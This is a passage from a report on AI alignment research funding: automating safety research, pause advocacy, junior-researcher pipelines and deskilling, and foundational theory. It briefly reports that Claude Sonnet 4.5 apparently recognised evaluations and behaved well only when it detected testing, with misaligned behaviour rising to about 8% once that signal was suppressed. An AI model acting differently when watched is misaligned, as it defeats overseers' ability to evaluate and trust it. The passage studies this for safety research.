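Dickens's other objection, which doesn't depend on predicting budgets, appears in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*. He argues that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are admitting that they can't solve it themselves. They face a problem of unknown difficulty, intend to use an untried method, and could cause a catastrophe if they fail. He thinks people should not attempt such a project. He has more respect for the defence that a company must go ahead because a competitor would otherwise build superintelligence with worse methods. But he wants any company that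 believes this to call its own plan unacceptably risky and support a global halt. By late 2026, Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits and the statement by AI company employees had partly met this demand.

### What the sceptics would fund

Neither Lermen nor Dickens proposes a large hiring programme for human alignment researchers. Dickens would fund efforts to slow AI down. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, a group that organises protests and letter-writing campaigns. He wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone has proven it safe. He doesn't expect this to work, but he doesn't expect alignment researchers to find a way to prevent extinction either, and he calls pause advocacy the least bad plan.

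Dickens's other reason is that advocacy gets little money. He reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities and concluded that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. He thinks an extra dollar does more there than in technical research, whether humans or AI do the research.

In his paper, Lermen asks researchers to treat automated AI research as a distinct safety problem and to design ways of overseeing it, but he proposes nothing about jobs or grants. In a comment that appears to be his, he also accepts that independent organisations can do useful work with AI on parts of the problem, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His 2025 post mainly criticises the leading companies' plan to rely on AI for the whole problem.

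Few people in this debate therefore argue for keeping the field human-led while AI development continues at full speed. The position makes most sense when combined with a slowdown, which would give human researchers more time to do the research.

Supporters of automation, including Carlsmith, reply that there may not be enough time, in which case a field without AI help would be too slow. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a forum post about a conference of pause campaigners, argued that individuals who withdraw from AI work can't slow it much, since many people who see no risk will carry on. The commenter concluded that the priority must be to solve alignment. Someone else replied that alignment is already so far behind that even a lot more resources probably wouldn't save it in time.

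Companies have similar doubts about slowing down alone. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause or slow AI development if systems begin to improve themselves faster than society can manage. But it warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which experts assessed in Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A slowdown is therefore a more serious possibility than when Carlsmith wrote in 2025, though commitments by some companies don't bind the rest.

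The reply is convincing against anyone who wants researchers to refuse AI help and hope to keep up. It is much weaker against Dickens, who thinks researchers will run out of time with or without AI help. If he is right about how little time there is, automated researchers may not finish either.

### Africa's four kinds of research task

David Africa's strategy note of March 2026 avoids a single forecast for "alignment research". He names five properties that determine how soon AI can take over a task:

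- how cheaply someone can check the output
- how well specified the task is
- how fast and direct the feedback is
- how much training data exists for that kind of work
- how many fields the task combines

A benchmark run does well on all five. The instructions are clear, errors show up quickly, and models have seen a lot of similar code. Someone who has to decide whether a threat is worth studying may wait years for feedback and has to combine technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge. Because the properties tend to go together, Africa sorts research into four categories:

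| Kind of task | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Run a set of benchmarks on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Find a new proof strategy or design a new test for sycophancy | On the middle trend, people can delegate open-ended experiments by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| Formalisation | Define what it means for one model to align its successor, precisely enough to write a protocol | AI help roughly doubles progress, with no step change within 18 months |
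| Strategic judgement | Decide which research directions the field should pursue | Probably the last to go, and not substantially automated within 18 months |

Africa thinks formalisation is the bottleneck. Researchers on three of his team's five research agendas reported that they had not found the right precise questions. AI can suggest 20 ways to define a problem, but a person still has to recognise which one captures the original concern. As AI makes execution easier, a good choice of question becomes more valuable because researchers can act on it faster.

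He would therefore have grantmakers pay for open-ended technical work and formalisation, and stop paying for execution. His own team would concentrate on formalisation and strategy, and build tools to handle the rest. He also favours, with low confidence, hiring many people with good research taste. He says the forecast could be wrong if someone finds a quick way to test whether a definition is good, for instance by generating predictions from it, or if taste turns out to be ordinary reasoning plus a large search, which AI could do well.

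### The forecast after nine months

Africa's 18 months run until September 2027, so only half the period has passed. His figures on task length have held up fairly well. They use the time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. He started from an estimate of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was too high, and projected about 30 hours by October 2026 in his slow case, 48 in the middle case and 96 in the fast one. In November, the evaluation group METR (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is just under his slow case. But METR also found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, faster than the 129 days in his middle case.

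Africa was too cautious about mathematics. In March he tentatively expected the automation of well-defined theoretical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind that of experimental work. At that point the best model had solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. By September models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, as Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI*.

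Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Finding a new proof strategy is the kind of open-ended work for which Africa advised grantmakers to keep paying people. That advice now looks out of date for problems that someone has already stated precisely.

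These results are a weaker test of formalisation. Riemann stated his hypothesis exactly more than 160 years ago, but researchers have no agreed definition of deceptive alignment for an AI to prove theorems about. Hard proofs can also require new definitions, but it is easier to check whether a definition helps prove a known statement than whether it captures a vague fear about AI.

Some direct evidence suggests that research judgement still lags. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

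In Chen and colleagues' August experiment, experts' ideas gave the agents no clear advantage, which is evidence against part of the forecast. But the benchmarks already defined success. AI may therefore become good at choosing methods well before it becomes good at choosing problems, and grantmakers who follow Africa should favour people who can pose problems over people who are good at solving them. That advice depends most on the forecast about formalisation, which is also the hardest to check, since Africa knew of no good benchmark for it.

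### Resolution's bet on theory and automation

Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, is trying to act on much the same view. It brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had earlier given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The organisation aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley.

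Resolution's founders argue that theory makes automated research easier to trust. Agents can produce far more ideas than people can follow up, so researchers need ways to throw out the bad ones. Experiments are one filter, and theory adds another because it yields predictions that can fail and claims that someone can try to prove. If each filter independently missed a fifth of the false results, only one false result in 25 would pass both. In practice their mistakes may be related, since a badly chosen definition could mislead both the theorist and the experimenter. For this reason, Resolution still relies on human taste and plans to collect data from experts' decisions to help models learn it.

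One example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can evaluate their claims. Resolution wants to prove that such methods make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data and some assumptions about how the system learns. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to do so either. It hopes instead to bring real training closer to the conditions the theorems assume, and to use experiments to check how much of the guarantee still holds. It also needs research on how models learn, because a proof that debate has a safe outcome would be useless if training never reached that outcome.

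The founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once under largely autonomous research directors. They are not confident that automation will work in time even if the AI is honest, partly because of the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. In an August debate published by the LessWrong user gustaf as *Transcript* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety plans, said that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, Resolution could still achieve its fallback aim of finding and publicising the obstacles. The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could be loud about such findings.

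Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for this plan. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. By comparison, Redwood Research, an established AI safety organisation, received $36 million from the same funder in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Resolution's grant equals about 16% of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct from Good Ventures to AI in 2026.

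Resolution says it will pay staff well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It will also buy model use and processors for small and medium-sized experiments. The full grant would come to $2 million per person with 80 staff, or $4 million with 40, so Resolution could pay for both salaries and computing unless the money has to last many years. Hobbhahn's largest proposed grant is the same size as Resolution's base, but he would spend nearly all of it on running automated work.

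So a funder can quickly pay for both people and automation. It is less clear whether the field can supply the people. Resolution's first researchers already worked on alignment, at the UK institute and Timaeus, so their move adds nobody to the field. The organisation admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it does not plan to train beginners. Its small budget for regranting could help other groups, but not if they are looking for the same few people. The better test of whether Resolution enlarges the field will be how many of its eventual 40 to 80 staff come from outside alignment research, such as mathematicians who would otherwise have stayed in universities.

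### Where the three positions differ

The table compares the case for shifting now, made mainly by Hobbhahn and Carlsmith, with the two alternatives. The last four rows list the questions on which the three positions differ.

| | Shift now | Human-led field or slowdown | Selective shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would fund** | Automated safety work, and the tools and tests it needs | Campaigns for a slowdown, with people doing research in the time gained | Judgement, formalisation and theory, plus tools for routine work |
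| **Would cut** | Some of the time experts spend carrying out projects themselves | Reliance on AI to solve alignment; for Dickens, extra money for technical research | Jobs and grants mainly for routine execution |
| **Fears most** | Human research is too slow when AI starts improving itself | Automation speeds up capabilities and gives companies an excuse to continue | AI does a great deal of work on badly chosen questions |
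| **Can AI speed up alignment as much as capabilities?** | Perhaps, if people prepare early | Probably not | For well-specified work, but not yet for formalisation |
| **Will companies use enough AI for safety?** | They might not, so people should push for it now | Dickens expects them to put most of it into capabilities | Resolution wants a strong independent effort as well |
| **Can the world slow AI development in time?** | It would help, but nobody should count on it | Perhaps not, but Dickens sees no better plan | Resolution plans for superintelligence within a few years |
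| **Will AI soon judge which questions matter?** | Hobbhahn expects it eventually and wants to prepare | Lermen doubts it will happen before AI is dangerous | Africa expects no substantial automation before September 2027 |

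## Whether the field can keep producing senior researchers

If people still have to decide which questions matter, the field needs a steady supply of researchers with the taste to do it. Africa would stop paying for routine execution and spend more on these researchers, but most of them developed their taste by doing that routine work.

Suppose a junior researcher re-implements a method from a paper and gets a surprisingly good result. A mentor suspects that some test questions were in the training data, and is right. Next time, the junior checks that first. After a few hundred corrections like this, the junior can often tell which results will hold up and which projects are worth starting. Mentors can't easily write this knowledge down, so it is hard to teach in a course.

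Software engineers learn in much the same way. In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani (2026) credits almost all of his taste to writing boilerplate code, fixing bugs and solving problems thousands of times. He expects AI agents to take over that practice, so juniors will have to seek out taste and judgement deliberately.

Automation could interrupt the development of senior researchers in two ways. Employers may hire fewer juniors, because AI can do the routine work that used to justify a junior's salary. The juniors they do hire may learn less if an agent does the work for them. This is called deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task.

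Alignment has some protection that ordinary industries lack. A company usually trains juniors as a by-product of work it needs anyway, but philanthropic funders pay for alignment training directly, through fellowships. They could keep doing this even if the trainees' routine output became worthless.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, found that organisations had many talented juniors to choose from but too few senior people to supervise them. One senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. A three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently.

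AI is making employers more selective. Interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of coding tools, because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted bad code that someone had to rewrite later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems.

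That is still a forecast. At the time, technical organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", who can quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. Most of them expected "Connectors", who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years. A commenter on the report points out that a typical organisation has had one Connector, its founder, while everyone else iterates. So employers may soon want many more Connectors, whom the field has needed only in small numbers.

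MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the organisations itself, and it runs a large fellowship, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a crucial route to jobs. It hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report predicted demand. The reported shortage of mentors is more credible than the forecasts because interviewees were describing their own hiring. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also found that shortage, but it relies a good deal on MATS, so it is only partly independent.

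### More fellows than jobs

Research fellowships are growing, which suggests that funders have not yet given up on junior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, three to four times Transformer's count of full-time researchers in 2025.

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many also take fewer people than they have room for. MATS (2026) moved to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity and added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations to its autumn programme. Each autumn fellow receives housing, meals, travel and a monthly computing budget of $8,000, which is more than the monthly stipend of $5,000.

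MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* studied 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80% were working in AI safety. Clay calls this result directional. He found the fellows through LinkedIn, where people who left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship, and he did not formally define AI safety work. He also found that 72 of the 647, or 11%, had gone on to another fellowship, so some of the 2026 graduates may be counted twice.

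That placement rate seems unlikely to hold as the number of fellows grows. Placing 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would take 1,600 to 2,000 jobs in one year. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of adverts, up to March 2026, on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Only 1,571 asked for research skills, or about 520 a year across all levels of seniority. That is far fewer than the fellows would need, although the comparison is rough because one advert can lead to several hires, employers fill many posts without advertising, and some fellows return to university.

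Few of the advertised jobs suit beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four of these (6%) were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The early-career share was almost the same on Anthropic's much larger job board, though most of the jobs there aren't safety work. But the 69 roles included directors and chiefs of staff as well as researchers, and only 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four.

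These figures don't show that junior jobs have disappeared. An earlier analysis, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), found that junior and mid-career roles made up most of the board and had grown the most. But it counted people with one to four years' experience as junior, while the 2026 snapshot did not count roles requiring more than two years as early-career, so much of the difference could come from the definitions. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for many jobs in the field. The leaders Barnes surveyed made an exception for technical research, the work this report is about.

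The pipeline is therefore growing overall, but it narrows sharply after the fellowship, when people need a job with a mentor. The shortage of senior researchers could explain this narrowing even without automation. If AI does reduce demand for the execution work done by junior researchers, as employers expect, it will narrow the pipeline further where it is already narrowest.

### Young workers in other AI-exposed jobs

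Data on junior hiring are much better for the wider economy. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, then compared employment by age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and 16%, using a different method. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread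 job losses.

The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. A research field could lose its junior researchers the same way without anyone noticing, since nobody counts the jobs an organisation decides not to advertise.

Young workers lost ground mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mainly complements workers, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists' summary of the study, links this to two kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment fell in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment grew in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Research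 taste is tacit, but much of what a junior alignment researcher can offer an employer in the first year is codified.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap narrows when they account for education. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The study shows that junior hiring can fall while senior employment holds up, the pattern critics of reallocation fear. It is weaker evidence that AI is responsible, and it covers too short a period to show a later shortage of seniors.

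### Learning while AI does the work

A junior who gets a job may still learn less from it if AI helps with the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this at Anthropic. In the trial, 52 programmers were asked to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

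The AI group learned less on average, scoring 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The biggest gap was on questions about debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them how the library worked. A junior researcher learns in the same way from a broken experiment. The group without AI did better at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

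How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted participants in the AI group by their behaviour:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or check errors | 4 | 24% |
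| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The groups were also so small that one or two people could change an average a lot.

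The trial lasted about an hour and tested whether people had learned a tool, whereas research taste takes years to develop and is much harder to test. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o that people had to question. Shen and Tamkin expect people would learn even less with an agent, because they would not have to think about what to ask. Alignment researchers now work mainly with agents, so the trial may understate the problem.

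Other studies suggest something similar, although their designs are weaker on this point. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask for AI help in the middle phase. In the last phase, without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, and the others solved 3.86. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A more useful finding for employers is that people did worse on their own afterwards than their performance with AI suggested.

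*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern associated with AI use was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. One explanation is that the contests, which ban AI, select for people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practice. When alignment employers judge fellows by AI-assisted projects, two fellows can produce the same work even though only one of them has learned anything. Employers could learn more by setting some tests without AI.

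No one yet knows whether juniors across the field are learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly show how people apply skills they already have. OpenAI's count of agent workdays, for example, does not measure what the humans learned. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale.

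### A two-year cut, worked through

A simple illustration shows how long a break in training could matter. The numbers are invented, and they describe a field of constant size.

Suppose the field has 100 senior researchers, and 10% of them leave each year. It takes in 40 juniors a year, and a quarter of them become senior after four years. Ten seniors leave and ten juniors replace them, so the total stays at 100. If *S* is the number of seniors at the end of a year and *E* is the number of juniors who start in a year, then

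*S*(*t*) = 0.9 × *S*(*t* − 1) + 0.25 × *E*(*t* − 4)

Now suppose funders decide that AI will soon do the juniors' work. They cut the intake from 40 to 10 in years one and two, then change their minds and restore it.

| End of year | New seniors that year | Total seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| 7 | 10 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 90.7 |
| 16 | 10 | 95.0 |

Nothing seems wrong for four years. The number of seniors then drops to about 86, and ten years after that low the field is still 5 seniors short. Altogether, 15 people who would have become senior never do. Since a senior stays for ten years on average, the field loses 150 years of senior work.

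A funder who cut the intake of new researchers at the start of 2027 would save money at once but would not see fewer senior researchers until 2031, about three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The loss might never matter if the automation arrived on time and could replace senior judgement, but if it could replace only the work of carrying out the research, the funder would find out too late to train anyone for 2031.

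The example probably overstates the damage in one respect, because a 75% cut in juniors would remove less than 75% of future seniors if programmes cut their least promising applicants first. But programmes can't be very sure which applicants those are, since acceptance rates are below 3% and reviewers have little time for each application. The real field is growing, so a cut would probably show up as slower growth in the number of seniors, which is even harder to notice than a fall.

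### Ways to make up the loss

AI might train people faster than the old routine did. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents made about 150 scored attempts at a problem within 48 hours. A junior who predicted the result of each attempt before seeing it could get years of practice in a few weeks. AI could also explain a confusing result when no mentor is free. The results for participants who asked for explanations in Shen and Tamkin's trial give some support to this idea.

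But juniors would have to make those predictions themselves, which is easy to skip when an agent chooses the experiments and summarises the results. None of these studies measured research taste, so the idea remains untested. AI tutoring would also have to work extremely well to justify a deep cut. In the illustration, only 10 juniors a year start during the cut, so all of them, rather than the usual quarter, would have to become senior to supply the usual 10 new seniors. Faster training is a much better reason to keep the intake up and get more seniors from it.

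The field could also recruit people who are already senior elsewhere. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to join the field, who had 15 years' experience on average, and with 7 organisation leaders and talent specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet interviewees reported that posts stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 professionals no longer felt able to keep trying.

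Employers often could not interpret experience from outside the field, and candidates didn't know what employers wanted to see. Better hiring could fix some of this. However, most of the interviewees came from areas such as policy, operations, law and communications, so they could not fill a gap in senior alignment research. Mathematicians and computer scientists are closer substitutes, and they can move into the field, as Resolution's Daniel Murfet did from academic mathematics. In the illustration, about 15 people like him would cover the whole loss. They would bring research taste from their own subjects but would still have to learn which alignment questions matter.

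The hardest reply for critics of reallocation to answer is that more juniors don't help when there are too few mentors. If a thousand fellows finish their programmes and find nobody to supervise them, the field might lose few future senior researchers by funding fewer places. The MATS interviews support this, as does the gap between fellowships and jobs. The number of junior places, which some critics cite, therefore matters less than the number of juniors whose work a senior researcher regularly reviews.

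Yet a shortage of mentors also makes a past cut harder to repair. If one assumption in the illustration is changed, so that after the cut the field can take in only 40 juniors a year for every 100 seniors, the loss of seniors also reduces the number of juniors who can be trained, and the total settles at about 88 instead of returning to 100.

The priority should therefore be to protect senior researchers' time. If a mentor moves to building automation tools, junior researchers may lose their supervision even if every fellowship keeps its funding. Resolution's hiring could have that effect on the groups it recruits from. Funders could offset some of this by paying for research managers, who supervise other people's projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes them as particularly hard to find, but notes that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so more people could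 do the job.

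## What is lost when foundational research is put off

Experienced people are hardest to replace in foundational research, where a whole programme may depend on a handful of them. Such programmes are also slow, so they seem the obvious work to postpone if AI will soon do research. How much is lost by postponing them depends on how much of the work AI could do later, and on whether people need the results before they can safely let AI do it.

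### Two programmes

Agent foundations is the study, mostly mathematical and philosophical, of what it means to have goals, make decisions and reason about oneself. One of its problems concerns an AI that builds its own successor. Suppose the AI will switch on a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor, in turn, acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. Before approving it, the AI must establish that the successor's proofs are reliable. For any claim *P* that some action is safe, it needs to prove:

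if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that a consistent system of reasoning that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. An AI that relies on such proofs to approve a successor therefore can't give general approval to one that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve a successor that reasons from weaker assumptions, but that successor would have to build a weaker one still.

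The result matters because it rules out an obvious definition of justified trust in a successor, even though nobody expects real AI systems to vet their successors by formal proof. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, found a partial way around such obstacles by assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Researchers still don't agree on what it would mean for one AI system to align the next, although several companies plan to rely on AI systems to do this.

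Singular learning theory is about why a neural network learns one solution to a task and not another. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many settings of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produce the same behaviour. For example, if a model computes *y* = *abx*, with parameters *a* and *b*, and the right answer is always zero, any setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 works. The best settings therefore form two crossing lines rather than a single point. Neural networks have the same feature on a much larger scale.

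For a model trained on *n* examples, the theory scores each type of solution as roughly

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *L* is the average error per example and *λ* measures how complex the solution is. Learning favours the lowest *F*. In a textbook statistical model with *d* parameters, *λ* is *d*/2, which would be 1 for two parameters. In the *abx* example it is only 1/2, so the model is simpler than a count of its parameters suggests.

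Suppose a network can solve a task crudely (*L* = 0.10, *λ* = 5) or more accurately with a complicated method (*L* = 0.05, *λ* = 20). The formula favours the crude method up to about 2,300 examples and the complicated one after that, so a network could suddenly change how it works inside. Researchers at Timaeus, the group whose members helped to found Resolution, look for such changes during training. If researchers could predict these changes, developers might learn when a model picks up a dangerous way of reasoning and which data caused it. But the formula describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings at once, while companies adjust a single network step by step, and much of the remaining work is to connect the two.

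Few alignment researchers work on singular learning theory or agent foundations. Rough estimates for 2025 put 10 to 50 full-time people on the study of how models change during training, which includes most of the alignment work based on singular learning theory. The estimates give no total for agent foundations, which produced about ten papers that year, but they do cover closely related programmes. Between 1 and 10 people worked on how an AI can safely modify itself or build successors, and three worked on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents. By comparison, 100 to 200 people were trying to reverse-engineer neural networks.

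### Why a pause is hard to undo

When one person leaves a three-person programme, a third of what anyone knows about it is lost. Papers record the results that worked, but seldom the approaches that someone tried for six months and dropped, or the reasons a promising definition turned out to be useless. Anyone who restarts the programme years later has to find much of this out again.

Theoretical work is also hard to speed up by adding workers, because each step may depend on an idea from the previous one. Suppose a programme needs ten years of human work. Four of those years consist of steps that have to happen in order, and any number of agents can share the other six. If AI does the sequential part twice as fast as people and the rest 50 times as fast, the programme takes

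4/2 + 6/50 = 2.12 years

or about 25 months. A million more agents couldn't bring that below two years. If people had already done two of the sequential years, AI would need only 13 months to finish. These numbers are invented, but they show how early work on a few central problems could save a year at a time when a year matters a great deal.

The result depends heavily on how fast AI does the sequential part. AI systems can outnumber people and also think much faster. If they did the sequential steps 15 times as fast, the whole programme would take under five months and the early work would save less than two, so putting it off would lose little time. The speed-up would be smaller if people had to understand each new idea before letting the agents build on it, which seems likely while nobody fully trusts the agents.

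Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, had estimated that better tools alone could speed up his research by a factor of three to five. He cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 after his project moved from toy models to real ones, because experiments took longer, results became harder to judge, and more of the work consisted of thinking about which version of a method made sense. This is one person's guess, and newer agents may do better, but the same difficulties should make foundational research slow to automate.

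Third, postponing foundational research could make the automated research worse. Cotton-Barratt describes a situation in which developers are better at training aligned systems than at measuring whether a system is aligned. Agents that kept improving their score on the best available measure could then produce worse results than people following their best guess. Better measures depend on better concepts, so if the field postpones conceptual work until the agents arrive, those agents may optimize for the wrong thing.

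### Three retreats and their reasons

Some prominent groups have already cut back on foundational work. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved toward more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) called it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and made public communication and policy its new priorities. It said in a newsletter that it had become relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In June, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI kept supporting some technical research, but by December it described progress as far too slow to prevent disaster.

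The researchers lost time even before the break happened. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process, and later grant applications and job hunting, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. In August he had been out of a job for more than a month and had no funding. Demski kept working on the subject, though, and others are still publishing on it. The programme therefore survived its main sponsor's withdrawal, but its researchers lost months of work and had less secure jobs.

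A reader of MIRI's June newsletter objected that the point of pausing AI is to use the extra time, so an organisation that campaigns for a pause should want the research available when the pause comes. MIRI could answer that the research won't matter without a pause, and that it has to choose between research and campaigning. It is unclear from MIRI's record whether the research was a good bet. An employee, giving a personal view in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. The same employee said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

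Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team retreated from a different long-term goal. It had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, working out every step of the computation inside them. The team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it would work on problems more directly relevant to safety and measure progress through concrete tasks.

The main reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's internal activity into components people can name. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced the original activity, but in hindsight it couldn't say how much a better score mattered. When the team tried the components on practical problems, several expected advantages didn't appear. For instance, it had predicted that detectors built from them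 would work better on unfamiliar material, and they mostly didn't.

The team contrasted this with a success at Anthropic that took little effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The most effective signal came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

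The team also thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it favoured work that would pay off by then. But it said tight feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away. Another reason was that more capable models had more interesting behaviour to study. The team did not list an expectation that AI will soon do the research among its reasons.

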